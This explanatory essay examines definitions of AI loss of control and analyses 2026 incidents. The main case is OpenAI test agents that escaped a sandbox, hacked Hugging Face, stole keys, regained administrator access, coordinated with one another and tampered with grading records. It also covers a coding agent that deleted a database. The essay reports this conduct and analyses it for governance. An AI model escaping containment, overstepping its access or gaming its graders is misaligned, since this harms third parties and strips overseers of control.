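# What Counts as Losing Control of an Advanced AI: Escape, Freedom and Where the Threshold Lies

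## What an AI system consists of and what can get out

Loss of control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means roughly that people can no longer direct or stop a system that they built or use. Researchers, companies and governments all use the phrase but disagree about what has to happen before it applies. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date". The paper gives its range as running from a chatbot that gets round one of its safety rules to a superintelligent system that resists shutdown while it gathers resources across the world. The press and the public also use looser words, such as "escaped", "gone rogue" and "free".

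The question became practical in July 2026, when models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that "escaped its control". Within weeks, the developers Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

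In a case like that, the parts of the system can end up in different places, so whether anything escaped depends on the part in question.

### The parts

The central part of an AI system is the model, which for practical purposes is a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights determine how the model behaves because they set how much importance it gives to each part of its input. During training, a computer works through a great many examples and changes the weights a little each time, until the outputs improve. The file then contains what the model has learned. Anyone who can read the file can copy it, and the copy works exactly as well as the original, but a file does nothing while it is only stored on a disk.

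The weights need hardware to produce an output. In practice, they run on specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which load the weights into memory and use them to compute a response to the input text or image. This step is called inference, and the chips, software and data centres are together called "compute". Few places have enough compute for the most capable models. Bollinger and colleagues report that every reasoning step of an agent at that level has to pass through one of a small number of cloud providers. They also describe agents that run entirely on their users' own machines, where outsiders can see much less.

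A model that only answers questions can do little outside the chat window, but an agent can do more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system that can use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". It runs in a loop. An ordinary program, called the scaffold, sends the model a task, and the model returns text. If the text contains a command, the scaffold carries it out (runs some code, opens a web page, sends a message) and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next command, and so on for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

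An agent's tools are the things it can command. Many tools require a password or a digital key, so what an agent can do depends heavily on which passwords and keys it has or finds. Thousands of agents can run on one set of weights at the same time, each with its own task, tools and passwords.

Developers usually test the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the agent's commands can access, for instance by blocking the internet or most of the file system. Sandboxes are also software and, like other software, have flaws.

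The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and ought to be able to direct and stop it. During a test the operator is normally the developer; after release it may be a customer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model itself: monitor how people use it, limit the rate of use, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. All of these measures require the model to run on machines, or through accounts, that the developer controls.

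*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the "AI model", which is the engine, from the "AI system", which is the engine together with everything around it. Bollinger and colleagues argue that loss of control is a property of the system in which a model operates, and that people who examine only the model will miss it.

### One test, three events

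Suppose a company wants to know how well its new model can hack. It builds a dummy network, tells an agent to break into it, seals both in a sandbox without internet access and leaves the test running overnight. In the morning an engineer reports that the AI got out, which could mean several quite different things.

The agent may have found a flaw in the sandbox and used it to reach another company's server, which is called a sandbox escape. The agent sent commands across the boundary, but its weights did not move. The company running the test still computes every step on its own chips, so if the engineer shuts the test down, no further commands go out. The damage may outlast the test, because a shutdown doesn't undo the theft of data, and a program that the agent planted on the other server may keep running without any AI controlling it.

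Alternatively, the file of weights may have turned up on a machine somewhere else. This is called exfiltration, or self-exfiltration if the model itself copied the file rather than a thief or an employee. Shutting down the test does not affect the copy, which does not depend on the original. But the copy may sit idle for years, because a person or an agent has to load it onto suitable hardware before it can act. *MAIAM* describes the consequences for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot use any of the interventions listed above on a downloaded copy, and the new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and connect the model to tools without the developer knowing. A stolen copy puts the developer in the same position.

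The remaining possibility is that nothing leaves the company's computers. The agent may have used a company password to secretly start more agents on the company's spare machines. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls this a rogue deployment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, meaning a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". The company owns the machines and could cut their power within minutes, but it would first have to know which ones the agents were using.

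One of these events can lead to another. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox might go on to copy the weights, which might then run as agents on rented machines. An agent could also get out while the weights stay inside. Its scaffold is a small program, which could run on an outside computer and use a stolen key to send each step to the company's model. The company could then stop the agent by cancelling the key. Bollinger and colleagues expect such cases to matter more, and the theft of weights to matter somewhat less, as capability comes to depend on the computing power used when a model runs.

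An AI can also do serious harm without escaping. The same paper cites a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in which a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. According to the paper, the agent was working as designed.

### Five conditions

"Real freedom" has no agreed technical meaning. The long glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has entries for control, misalignment and sandboxing, and none for escape, rogue or freedom. People who say that an AI has escaped or become free variously have in mind one or more of these conditions:

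1. It acts outside its permitted boundary.
2. It runs without permission.
3. It keeps itself running.
4. Nobody can stop it at acceptable cost.
5. It pursues ends that nobody gave it.

Acting outside a boundary is the easiest condition to meet, since the boundary may be a sandbox wall or merely an instruction. Whether a system has crossed it depends on what the operator permitted, which may differ from what the sandbox made technically possible. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, recalls that Anthropic told an early version of its model Mythos to try to break out of its sandbox, and that the model succeeded and emailed a researcher about it.

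Whether copies of an AI are running without permission doesn't depend on what they do. A hidden set of agents could do only dull, harmless work and still qualify. Stolen weights are a harder case. A thief who runs them has no permission from the developer, but the copies probably fall outside METR's definition of a rogue deployment because a human knows about them and directs them.

An agent that keeps itself running no longer depends on its operator keeping poor track of their own bills and machines. It has to find computing power, buy or steal it, copy itself there and start again when someone deletes a copy. The full version of this is called autonomous replication. METR assessed agents inside four leading companies in early 2026 and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

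The condition about stopping doesn't specify who "nobody" covers or what cost is acceptable. An operator may have lost all influence over an agent that a cloud provider can still switch off, and a government may have options that neither of them has. Wiping one server is a nuisance, but wiping a data centre that hospitals rely on is a much more serious decision. The condition can also hold when no machine has resisted anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) counts it as accidental loss of control when people depend on AI for so long that they cannot collectively decide to shut it off. For open-weight models, the answer depends on whether "it" means a copy or the model, because the owner of each computer can stop the copy on it but the developer cannot recall the model.

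Nolan distinguishes the events of July, in which OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it, from two more serious cases. A model that copied itself to other machines and multiplied would be a bigger loss of control. A model that nobody could locate or shut off would be a different and more difficult problem.

The condition about ends does not depend on where the model is. A model that stayed in its sandbox and appeared to do its task while pursuing something else would meet this condition, and perhaps no other. A model can also meet other conditions without meeting this one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Nolan interviewed, said that the models in July never deviated from the goal OpenAI had set them, a high score on a hacking test. They pursued it by means that nobody intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well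 by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing it as intended. Whether an unwanted route to an assigned goal amounts to an end of the model's own depends partly on how one describes the goal.

Older technology can also meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. An ordinary computer worm, which contains no AI, runs without permission and keeps itself running, sometimes for years, but no one would say it has goals.

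### A definition is a choice among them

Defining loss of control means deciding which of the five conditions have to hold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* acknowledges in a note to its glossary that authors use "non-equivalent definitions", and that its own entries define the terms only for that document.

Which choice is better depends on the purpose. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, distinguishes people who define AI in order to build it, to study its effects on society, or to regulate it. Definitions of losing control also depend on their purpose. An engineer who wants early warning has reason to count every crossed boundary as a loss of control, while someone planning for a national emergency will care much more about whether anyone can still stop the system.

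A poor choice of definition has serious consequences for lawmakers, because the definition determines whom the law binds and when, and it can become outdated. The review gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade.

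Whether loss of control has already happened also depends on the definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. By that low standard, it would be hard to deny that control has already been lost more than once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and in February it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this.

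A single paper can use "loss of control" in both senses. Bollinger and colleagues write that a chatbot which circumvents a guardrail is "technically a loss of control event", and also that they could not check their methods against real incidents, "because none have been confirmed". Each statement is defensible, but the phrase means something different in each.

Official wording is similarly ambiguous. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, the "or" means that losing any one of those abilities counts as losing control. The head of MI5, the British security service, warned in October 2025 of systems that "may evade human oversight and control", which could mean agents that nobody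 has noticed, agents that nobody can stop, or both.

In a July 2025 report commissioned by the British government, the research organisation RAND urged governments to establish a clear, shared definition of loss of control with developers, according to the House of Lords Library. Müller and Snell (2026) still objected that even authors who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is.

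## What control means and how loss of control is defined

Müller and Snell raised that objection with Chin and Chiodo in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin et al., 2026). The four set out to define control before asking how AI might take it away. They draw on management theory and on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves.

On their account, control is the ability to set attainable goals and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a range of acceptable states. It has to be plausible, so nobody can be in control of travelling faster than light. Success by luck doesn't count, so nobody controls a fair lottery, including the winner. A goal that would come about anyway doesn't count either, so people don't control the sunrise. The reliability required depends on the person and the purpose. An engineer may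 need equipment to run 95% of the time, while a traveller may be content to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

Chin and colleagues start from what people want to get done, whereas most writers on AI describe control as something people have over a machine. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry even after a great harvest. Likewise, a company could have perfect command of its AI and still fail at everything it uses the AI for. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as in one of the paper's examples, a court system swamped with AI-generated fake evidence.

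### What being in control requires

According to the paper, a person, company or government needs four things to be in control. One is the ability to set goals and to replace them when they fail. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can change route, book a later flight or call off the trip. A tourist who refuses to leave the planned route may lose the whole holiday, because failing to revise a small goal can undermine the larger goals it serves. A deadlocked parliament has lost the ability to set goals, although it keeps its formal powers.

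Another is a working control loop, in which the system senses what is happening, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again. A thermostat does this with a room's temperature. Any stage can fail while the others work. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, which then gave unreliable readings. An Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 detected a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but failed to classify her accurately or predict her path. When Ayrton Senna's steering column broke at the San Marino Grand Prix in 1994, he could see the track but could no longer steer. For someone running an AI agent, the loop might consist of a log of the agent's commands, a person or program that reads the log, and a switch that cuts the agent off but is no help if the log goes unread.

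The loop also needs a large enough range of responses. In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated this as the law of requisite variety, under which a system can hold its course only if its responses match the disturbances from its surroundings. A heater that copes with mild winters, for example, may fail in a blizzard. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater that its owner has set never to run at full power has a smaller range of responses in practice than its design allows. Similarly, a government may be able to cut the power to a data centre but be unwilling to, in which case the option adds nothing to its control over AI. Ross Gruetzemacher argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that officials are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the harm from it will be manageable.

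Finally, the parts of the system must pursue goals that serve the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, whatever their goals outside work. In AI research, "alignment" usually refers to whether a model's goals fit human intentions, but here it covers employees, departments and machines. One of the paper's examples of misalignment is an Air Canada chatbot that gave customers discounts against company policy. Alignment often competes with variety. Strict rules make drivers more likely to serve the company's goals but leave them fewer ways to respond when a road closes. Similarly, limiting an AI agent's permissions makes it safer but less useful.

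### Who is in control, and of what

The definition can also be written as a function. Let g be a goal and s a system, meaning whatever someone uses to pursue the goal. Then f(g, s) = yes if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it, and f(g, s) = no otherwise. A person is in control of a goal g if some system s is available to them for which f(g, s) = yes. They are in control without qualification if f(g, s) = yes for every goal and system they choose.

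Someone can therefore control a large goal without controlling the smaller ones inside it. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock across a field without controlling where each sheep walks. One person can also lose control in an event while another keeps it, because they have different goals and systems. So a statement that people lost control of something is incomplete until one adds who lost it and at what level.

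By this definition people lose control all the time, and the authors accept this. They write that AI far below superintelligence can cause it and that the potential for such scenarios has "existed for a long time". The definition helps locate a fault, but it would be a poor warning of danger, because even a late parcel could count as a loss of control. In the essay *Engineering a Safer World*, a researcher who modelled the risk at the British government's AI Security Institute in 2024 calls loss of control "slippery" and favours the same cybernetic approach.

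### Control that nobody had

Chin and colleagues also cite an objection that Lee made in 2021: we never had control, so we cannot lose it.

People can have, and lose, control that is good enough to rely on, even if it is never certain. The objection would be right if control meant certainty. Chin and colleagues argue that absolute control is impossible because nobody can be sure of achieving a goal, no control loop is free of faults, no system can respond to every disturbance, and anyone who delegates work also hands over some power. But these reasons apply to lorries and hospitals as much as to AI, and people do lose control of lorries.

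The objection is stronger against particular claims about AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers can neither fully predict nor fully control the behaviour that comes out of training, so they cannot later lose the ability to do so. They can normally decide whether a model runs, on which machines and with which passwords, and they could lose those abilities. A definition of loss of control should name an ability that somebody had.

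### The main wordings

Most existing definitions are vaguer than that. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reviewed them and found no common one. They also looked for a suitable definition in other industries, without success. In car safety, loss of control can mean a swerve off the driver's intended path. In cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data, and in the nuclear industry either a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source. They argue that none of these fields has had to deal with a system that might itself drive the loss of control.

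The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review backed by many governments, describes hypothetical scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". That phrase has come to be treated as the report's definition, but the chapter on loss of control in the 2026 edition instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

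The definition of loss of control in the 2025 Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, also required that there be "no clear path" back to control. Its example of the systems concerned was AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* keeps the "no clear path" wording but drops AGI from the definition.

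The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It lists possible causes of loss of control, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed, but does not require any of them to be present.

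Stix and colleagues also quote several definitions from policy work. RAND's report on emergency preparedness describes situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 American policy proposal, describes a future system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The definition from the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Shanghai begins as the Safety Report's does, with systems outside anyone's control, but ends with "catastrophic and existential risks" instead of the lack of a clear path to regaining control.

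According to the review, definitions of loss of control differ on how capable the AI must be, whether people lose oversight or control, and whether they might regain it. Definitions also differ on whether harm is necessary, which Stix and colleagues treat as a matter of severity.

| Definition | How capable the AI must be | What people lose | Whether a way back may remain | Whether harm is required |
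|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | General-purpose; no level set | Anyone's control | No clear one | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose; no level set | Anyone's control | Only at extreme cost | Not in the wording |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Advanced, such as AGI | Human control | No clear one | No |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* | Advanced | Human control | No clear one | No |
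| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | General-purpose, with systemic risk | The ability to direct, modify or shut down | Yes | Not in the wording; a large impact elsewhere in the Code |
| RAND | Autonomous and general-purpose | Adequate oversight | Not mentioned | Yes, potentially catastrophic |
| Gladstone | Enough to escape all containment | Containment of its impact | No | Implied |
| IDAIS | General-purpose; no level set | Anyone's control | Not mentioned | Yes, a risk of catastrophe |

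Some authors in the review reserve loss of control for AI more intelligent than humans, or for superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The Gladstone wording is close to circular, since the only sure sign that a system is capable enough is that it has escaped. A high capability threshold would exclude most accidents with current agents, whatever those agents did.

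An operator can have some oversight of an agent without control over it, as when they watch it delete files but have no means of stopping it. In that case, the intervention stage of the control loop has failed. If the operator could stop the agent with one command but does not know it is running, they have lost oversight because the sensing stage has failed. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* includes both stages in its definition of control, which is monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary so that it does what people want. The definition does not include setting goals.

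The wordings also differ on whose control has to fail. "Anyone's control" is the strictest and, like METR's definition of a rogue deployment, seems to exclude a stolen model that a thief directs. The EU wording mentions only "humans", which could mean the developer, the customer or people in general. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, is more specific. It defines loss of control as a model departing from its authorised constraints so far that "a human operator" can no longer prevent or limit undesired outcomes.

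The Safety Report's condition on regaining control changed more between the two editions than it appears to have. Stix and colleagues, writing before the 2026 edition came out, noted that the 2025 wording, "no clear path", leaves it uncertain whether a very difficult and expensive recovery still counts as loss of control. Under the 2026 wording it does, because the condition now depends on the cost of recovery rather than on whether people know how to achieve it. Suppose a country could stop a spreading AI only by switching off its power grid for a month. The path would be clear, so the 2025 wording arguably would not apply, but the cost would be extreme, so the 2026 wording would. If a cheap remedy existed but nobody had thought of it yet, the 2025 wording would arguably apply and the 2026 wording would not. The EU Code is more lenient than either edition, because it lists irreversibility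 as a characteristic that contributes to a systemic risk, not as an essential one.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the Safety Report, states that irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". A harmless program that nobody could delete would be an example. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 wording because he reads it as limited to catastrophic and existential risks. The wording contains no such limit, however, and he concedes in a footnote that even irrecoverable cases will not always end in catastrophe.

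Similarly worded definitions of loss of control can differ in scope. The 2026 Safety Report limits its chapter to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people trying to control them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also includes passive loss, in which people cede control. According to the House of Lords Library, this could happen, for example, if AI decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee, if people trust automated decisions too much, or if competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise.

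### A deleted database

Stix and colleagues use a small real case to show how much the EU and Safety Report wordings differ. A coding agent deleted an entire production database, the live data a running service depends on, after being explicitly told not to change anything.

Taken literally, the EU wording covers this case. Someone gave the agent a clear instruction and it did the opposite, so people could not reliably direct it. They could still modify it and shut it down, but losing any one of these three abilities is enough. Stix and colleagues suggest that even a model that cheats on a test to get a high score would arguably qualify.

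The deletion may not count as loss of control under the Code. One disobeyed instruction doesn't show that people have lost the ability to direct a system reliably. If coding agents never followed instructions reliably, Lee's objection applies, because there was no such ability to lose. The Code also treats loss of control as a risk for developers to assess, not as an event. By "model" it means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and systemic risk has to involve a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. One company's lost data falls far short of that. The deletion is perhaps evidence of the risk, but that doesn't mean the risk has come true.

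The case does not meet the Safety Report's definition in either edition because, as Stix and colleagues note, regaining control of the agent was simple. It would still not meet the definition if the company had had no backup and gone bankrupt, because losing data is not the same as losing control. The Singapore and Gladstone definitions exclude the case for the same reason. RAND's definition is harder to apply. Oversight failed to constrain the agent and the result was unintended, but whether it was "potentially catastrophic" depends on whether a catastrophe for one company counts.

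According to Chin and colleagues, whether control was lost depends on the goal. The user wanted nothing to change but had no system that could ensure this, because the agent could delete the data and the instruction did not stop it. If the company kept a good backup, it remained in control of the larger goal of preserving its records. The agent's developer could still change or withdraw the product.

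Suppose the agent had also changed the administrators' passwords and carried on working. The company could no longer direct, modify or shut down the agent through its own accounts, and every part of the EU wording would apply from the company's point of view. But the firm hosting the server could still switch the agent off, so it would not be outside everyone's control.

### What each wording is good for

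The EU wording suits its purpose of giving developers early warning, but it would be far too broad for counting loss-of-control events. Stix and colleagues worry that without a workable definition, people will raise false alarms over incidents that fall short of loss of control, and that others will then dismiss the whole threat as speculative.

The "no clear path" wording describes an outcome to prevent. It is useful for deciding what research to fund, which is the purpose of the Singapore Consensus. It is less suited to an emergency, when people may not know whether a path back exists. RAND's wording works better then, because an official can observe that oversight has failed and that serious harm may follow, and can act without first determining whether the situation is recoverable.

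The 2026 Safety Report wording is most useful to planners, and Gruetzemacher builds his framework on the two cases it covers. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need plans for containing the system, removing the threat and recovering afterwards. If it would be impossible, no response plan can help, so governments have to prevent the situation from arising. Which case applies depends partly on what people built before the AI got loose. For example, Gruetzemacher proposes a physical means, kept in human hands, of rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure, which could help make recovery possible where it otherwise would not be.

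The Gladstone wording conveys the stakes but describes little beyond the worst case. By the time anyone could apply it with confidence, it would be too late to act.

Chin and colleagues' account is most useful after something has gone wrong, or when control has been lost without any single incident. Someone investigating the deleted database could use it to find out whether the user lacked a warning, a way to intervene in time, or an agent with tighter permissions, since each problem needs a different fix.

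## When agents break out of a test: the incidents of 2026

The agent that deleted a database damaged its own user's system, and the user could easily switch it off. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed incidents that are harder to classify. Agents in hacking tests had broken into the live systems of companies that had no part in the tests, and the developers learned of it days or months later.

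### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month. The other, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of what followed. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer, called a flag. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the filters that stop its products from carrying out dangerous hacking, and with models less inclined to refuse, to measure the most they could do. The agents had no direct internet connection and could reach only an internal service for installing software.

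According to a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents had internet access from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords, keys and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of its code. Along the way they used other people's accounts on four other online services.

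Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems, and the company reported it to the police. On 16 July it told the public, without yet knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network, where agents had by then gained full administrator access to a group of machines. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

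OpenAI could still identify the models and stop them. It halted the tests soon after looking into the alert, and early on 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model and its close relatives and locked away the weights. They had missed one little-used version, which they found and shut down on 29 July.

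Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved and worked together. They did this on behalf of METR, with a researcher from Redwood Research, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Was this already loss of control?

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers see the incident as the first real-world case of a "loss-of-control scenario". OpenAI was more guarded, writing of models reaching "a level of capability that could allow for real loss of control", which suggests that no such loss has happened yet.

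The argument for the observers' view has three premises. The agents crossed a boundary OpenAI had set, OpenAI did not know they had crossed it, and nobody at OpenAI was directing what they did after that. If all three are true, the argument goes, the agents were out of their operator's control, at least for a time.

Nobody disputes that the agents crossed a boundary. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, and some of them acknowledged the problem in their written reasoning, with one noting that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope". But agents had already reached the internet against OpenAI's intentions on 26 May, during training. If crossing that boundary is enough to count as a loss of control, OpenAI lost control more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

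It would also have lost control on other occasions that caused little alarm. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to fix the flaws. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal model after realising the model had left its sandbox. The barrier failed in that case, but OpenAI noticed and acted, which is roughly what controlling an imperfect system involves. A crossed boundary shows that a barrier has failed, but whether the operator has also lost control depends on what it knows and can do about the breach.

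Forlini (2026) emphasises in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in at Hugging Face until about a week after it happened. OpenAI knew more about the events leading up to it. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were getting past their limits, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity brought down the internal software service. Responders found that the agents had taken over the service, shut them out of it and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

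The second premise is therefore true of the intrusion but only partly true of the weeks before it. Some people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, but according to the company, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand the agents' messages to one another. In the control loop that Chin and colleagues describe, the company sensed the problem in June but made a poor decision about it, and in July it did not sense the problem until the damage was done. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection is now the general weakness. Developers quickly locked down their tests after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

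The third premise is true, but it does not show that OpenAI had lost control. OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". But agents are meant to work without someone choosing each step, so no human directs most of what any agent does, even when it is booking a train ticket. The premise would have to be that OpenAI could not have directed the agents if it had tried, and nobody tried during the intrusion.

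There is some evidence that the models would have responded to instructions that OpenAI did not give them. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. Running the model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than a hundred. However, OpenAI designed the test itself, in hindsight, and even a very low rate can matter when a company runs thousands of agents.

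The agents took direction from one another, which is more worrying than the lack of human orders. OpenAI describes an agent that held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead.

### Control lost and control left unused

All three premises are about what happened, but most definitions of loss of control are about what people can still do. In July, OpenAI had several means of control that it wasn't using.

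The most important missing safeguard was monitoring. OpenAI already had programs that check a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI could also have stopped the run in June, or removed the internal service through which the agents had already got out, as it did after the incident.

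OpenAI had lost other kinds of control. It tried to shut the agents out in early July, but the attempt failed within days, so it could no longer keep them off the internet with the measures it was using. It could not undo the theft, because agents had copied some private data into a public collection on Hugging Face. It had also lost sole control of the administrator rights to its internal software service. On 13 July agents stole the key that the service uses to sign administrator passes, and on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found a leftover copy and used it to regain administrator access.

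That access could have led to something much more serious, because an agent with administrator rights over the machines it runs on might be able to block its own shutdown or hide from the people looking for it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents tried to resist being shut down.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several of them. OpenAI took a week to find out, and until then its ability to stop them protected nobody. Most people would say that a car is out of control if its driver is asleep, even though the brakes still work. But waking a driver is much easier than repairing brakes at full speed, and OpenAI stopped the agents by ordinary means within days of understanding what was going on.

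It is probably fairest to say that OpenAI lost control of what its agents were doing from 8 July to 20 July but could still have stopped them at any point. The EU wording arguably covers this, since OpenAI could not reliably direct the models under the conditions in which it ran them. The 2026 Safety Report's wording does not, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Regaining control still disrupted OpenAI's work. The company paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

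Some critics reject this vocabulary altogether. Combs, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, quotes Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute. Gebru says that Hugging Face found it was under attack by bots, that OpenAI was the one using them, and that talk of "rogue" models then drew attention away from what the company had done. Her complaint fairly describes some of the coverage, but the incident can still be called a loss of control. A company can lose control of its models and be responsible for the result, just as a driver who falls asleep loses control of the car and is responsible for the crash.

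### Whose goal the agents pursued

The other dispute is about what the agents were trying to do, and it turns on how reward hacking works.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader can only check a stand-in for what the developer wants, such as whether the right answer appears at the end. If an agent gets a high score without doing the task, training reinforces that behaviour just as it would reinforce doing the task properly.

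OpenAI's standard illustration, about ten years old, is an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. In a newer example, from the training that preceded the July incident, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, handed in a copy and received a high reward. In its review, OpenAI found that agents probed the systems around them more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

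ExploitGym gave the agents strong reasons to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and they rarely gave up.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the models never strayed from the goal OpenAI had set fits this picture well. Nolan also quotes him contrasting this behaviour with a worse kind, in which a model pretends to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing another. Similarly, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, the company attacked, says that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He had noticed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud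 systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

Both were speaking in July, and details OpenAI published in August complicate their view. Most of the agents had already obtained the flags by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checks how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version contained no such check, so the extra days of hacking could not have raised their scores. Some agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work to deceive the grader, although OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

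Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information for the group. One wrote in its reasoning that "we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Pursuing a good score explains why an agent would steal answers and tamper with records. It explains less well why an agent would neglect its own test to help with other agents' tests, though agents did trade favours, and some may have expected help in return.

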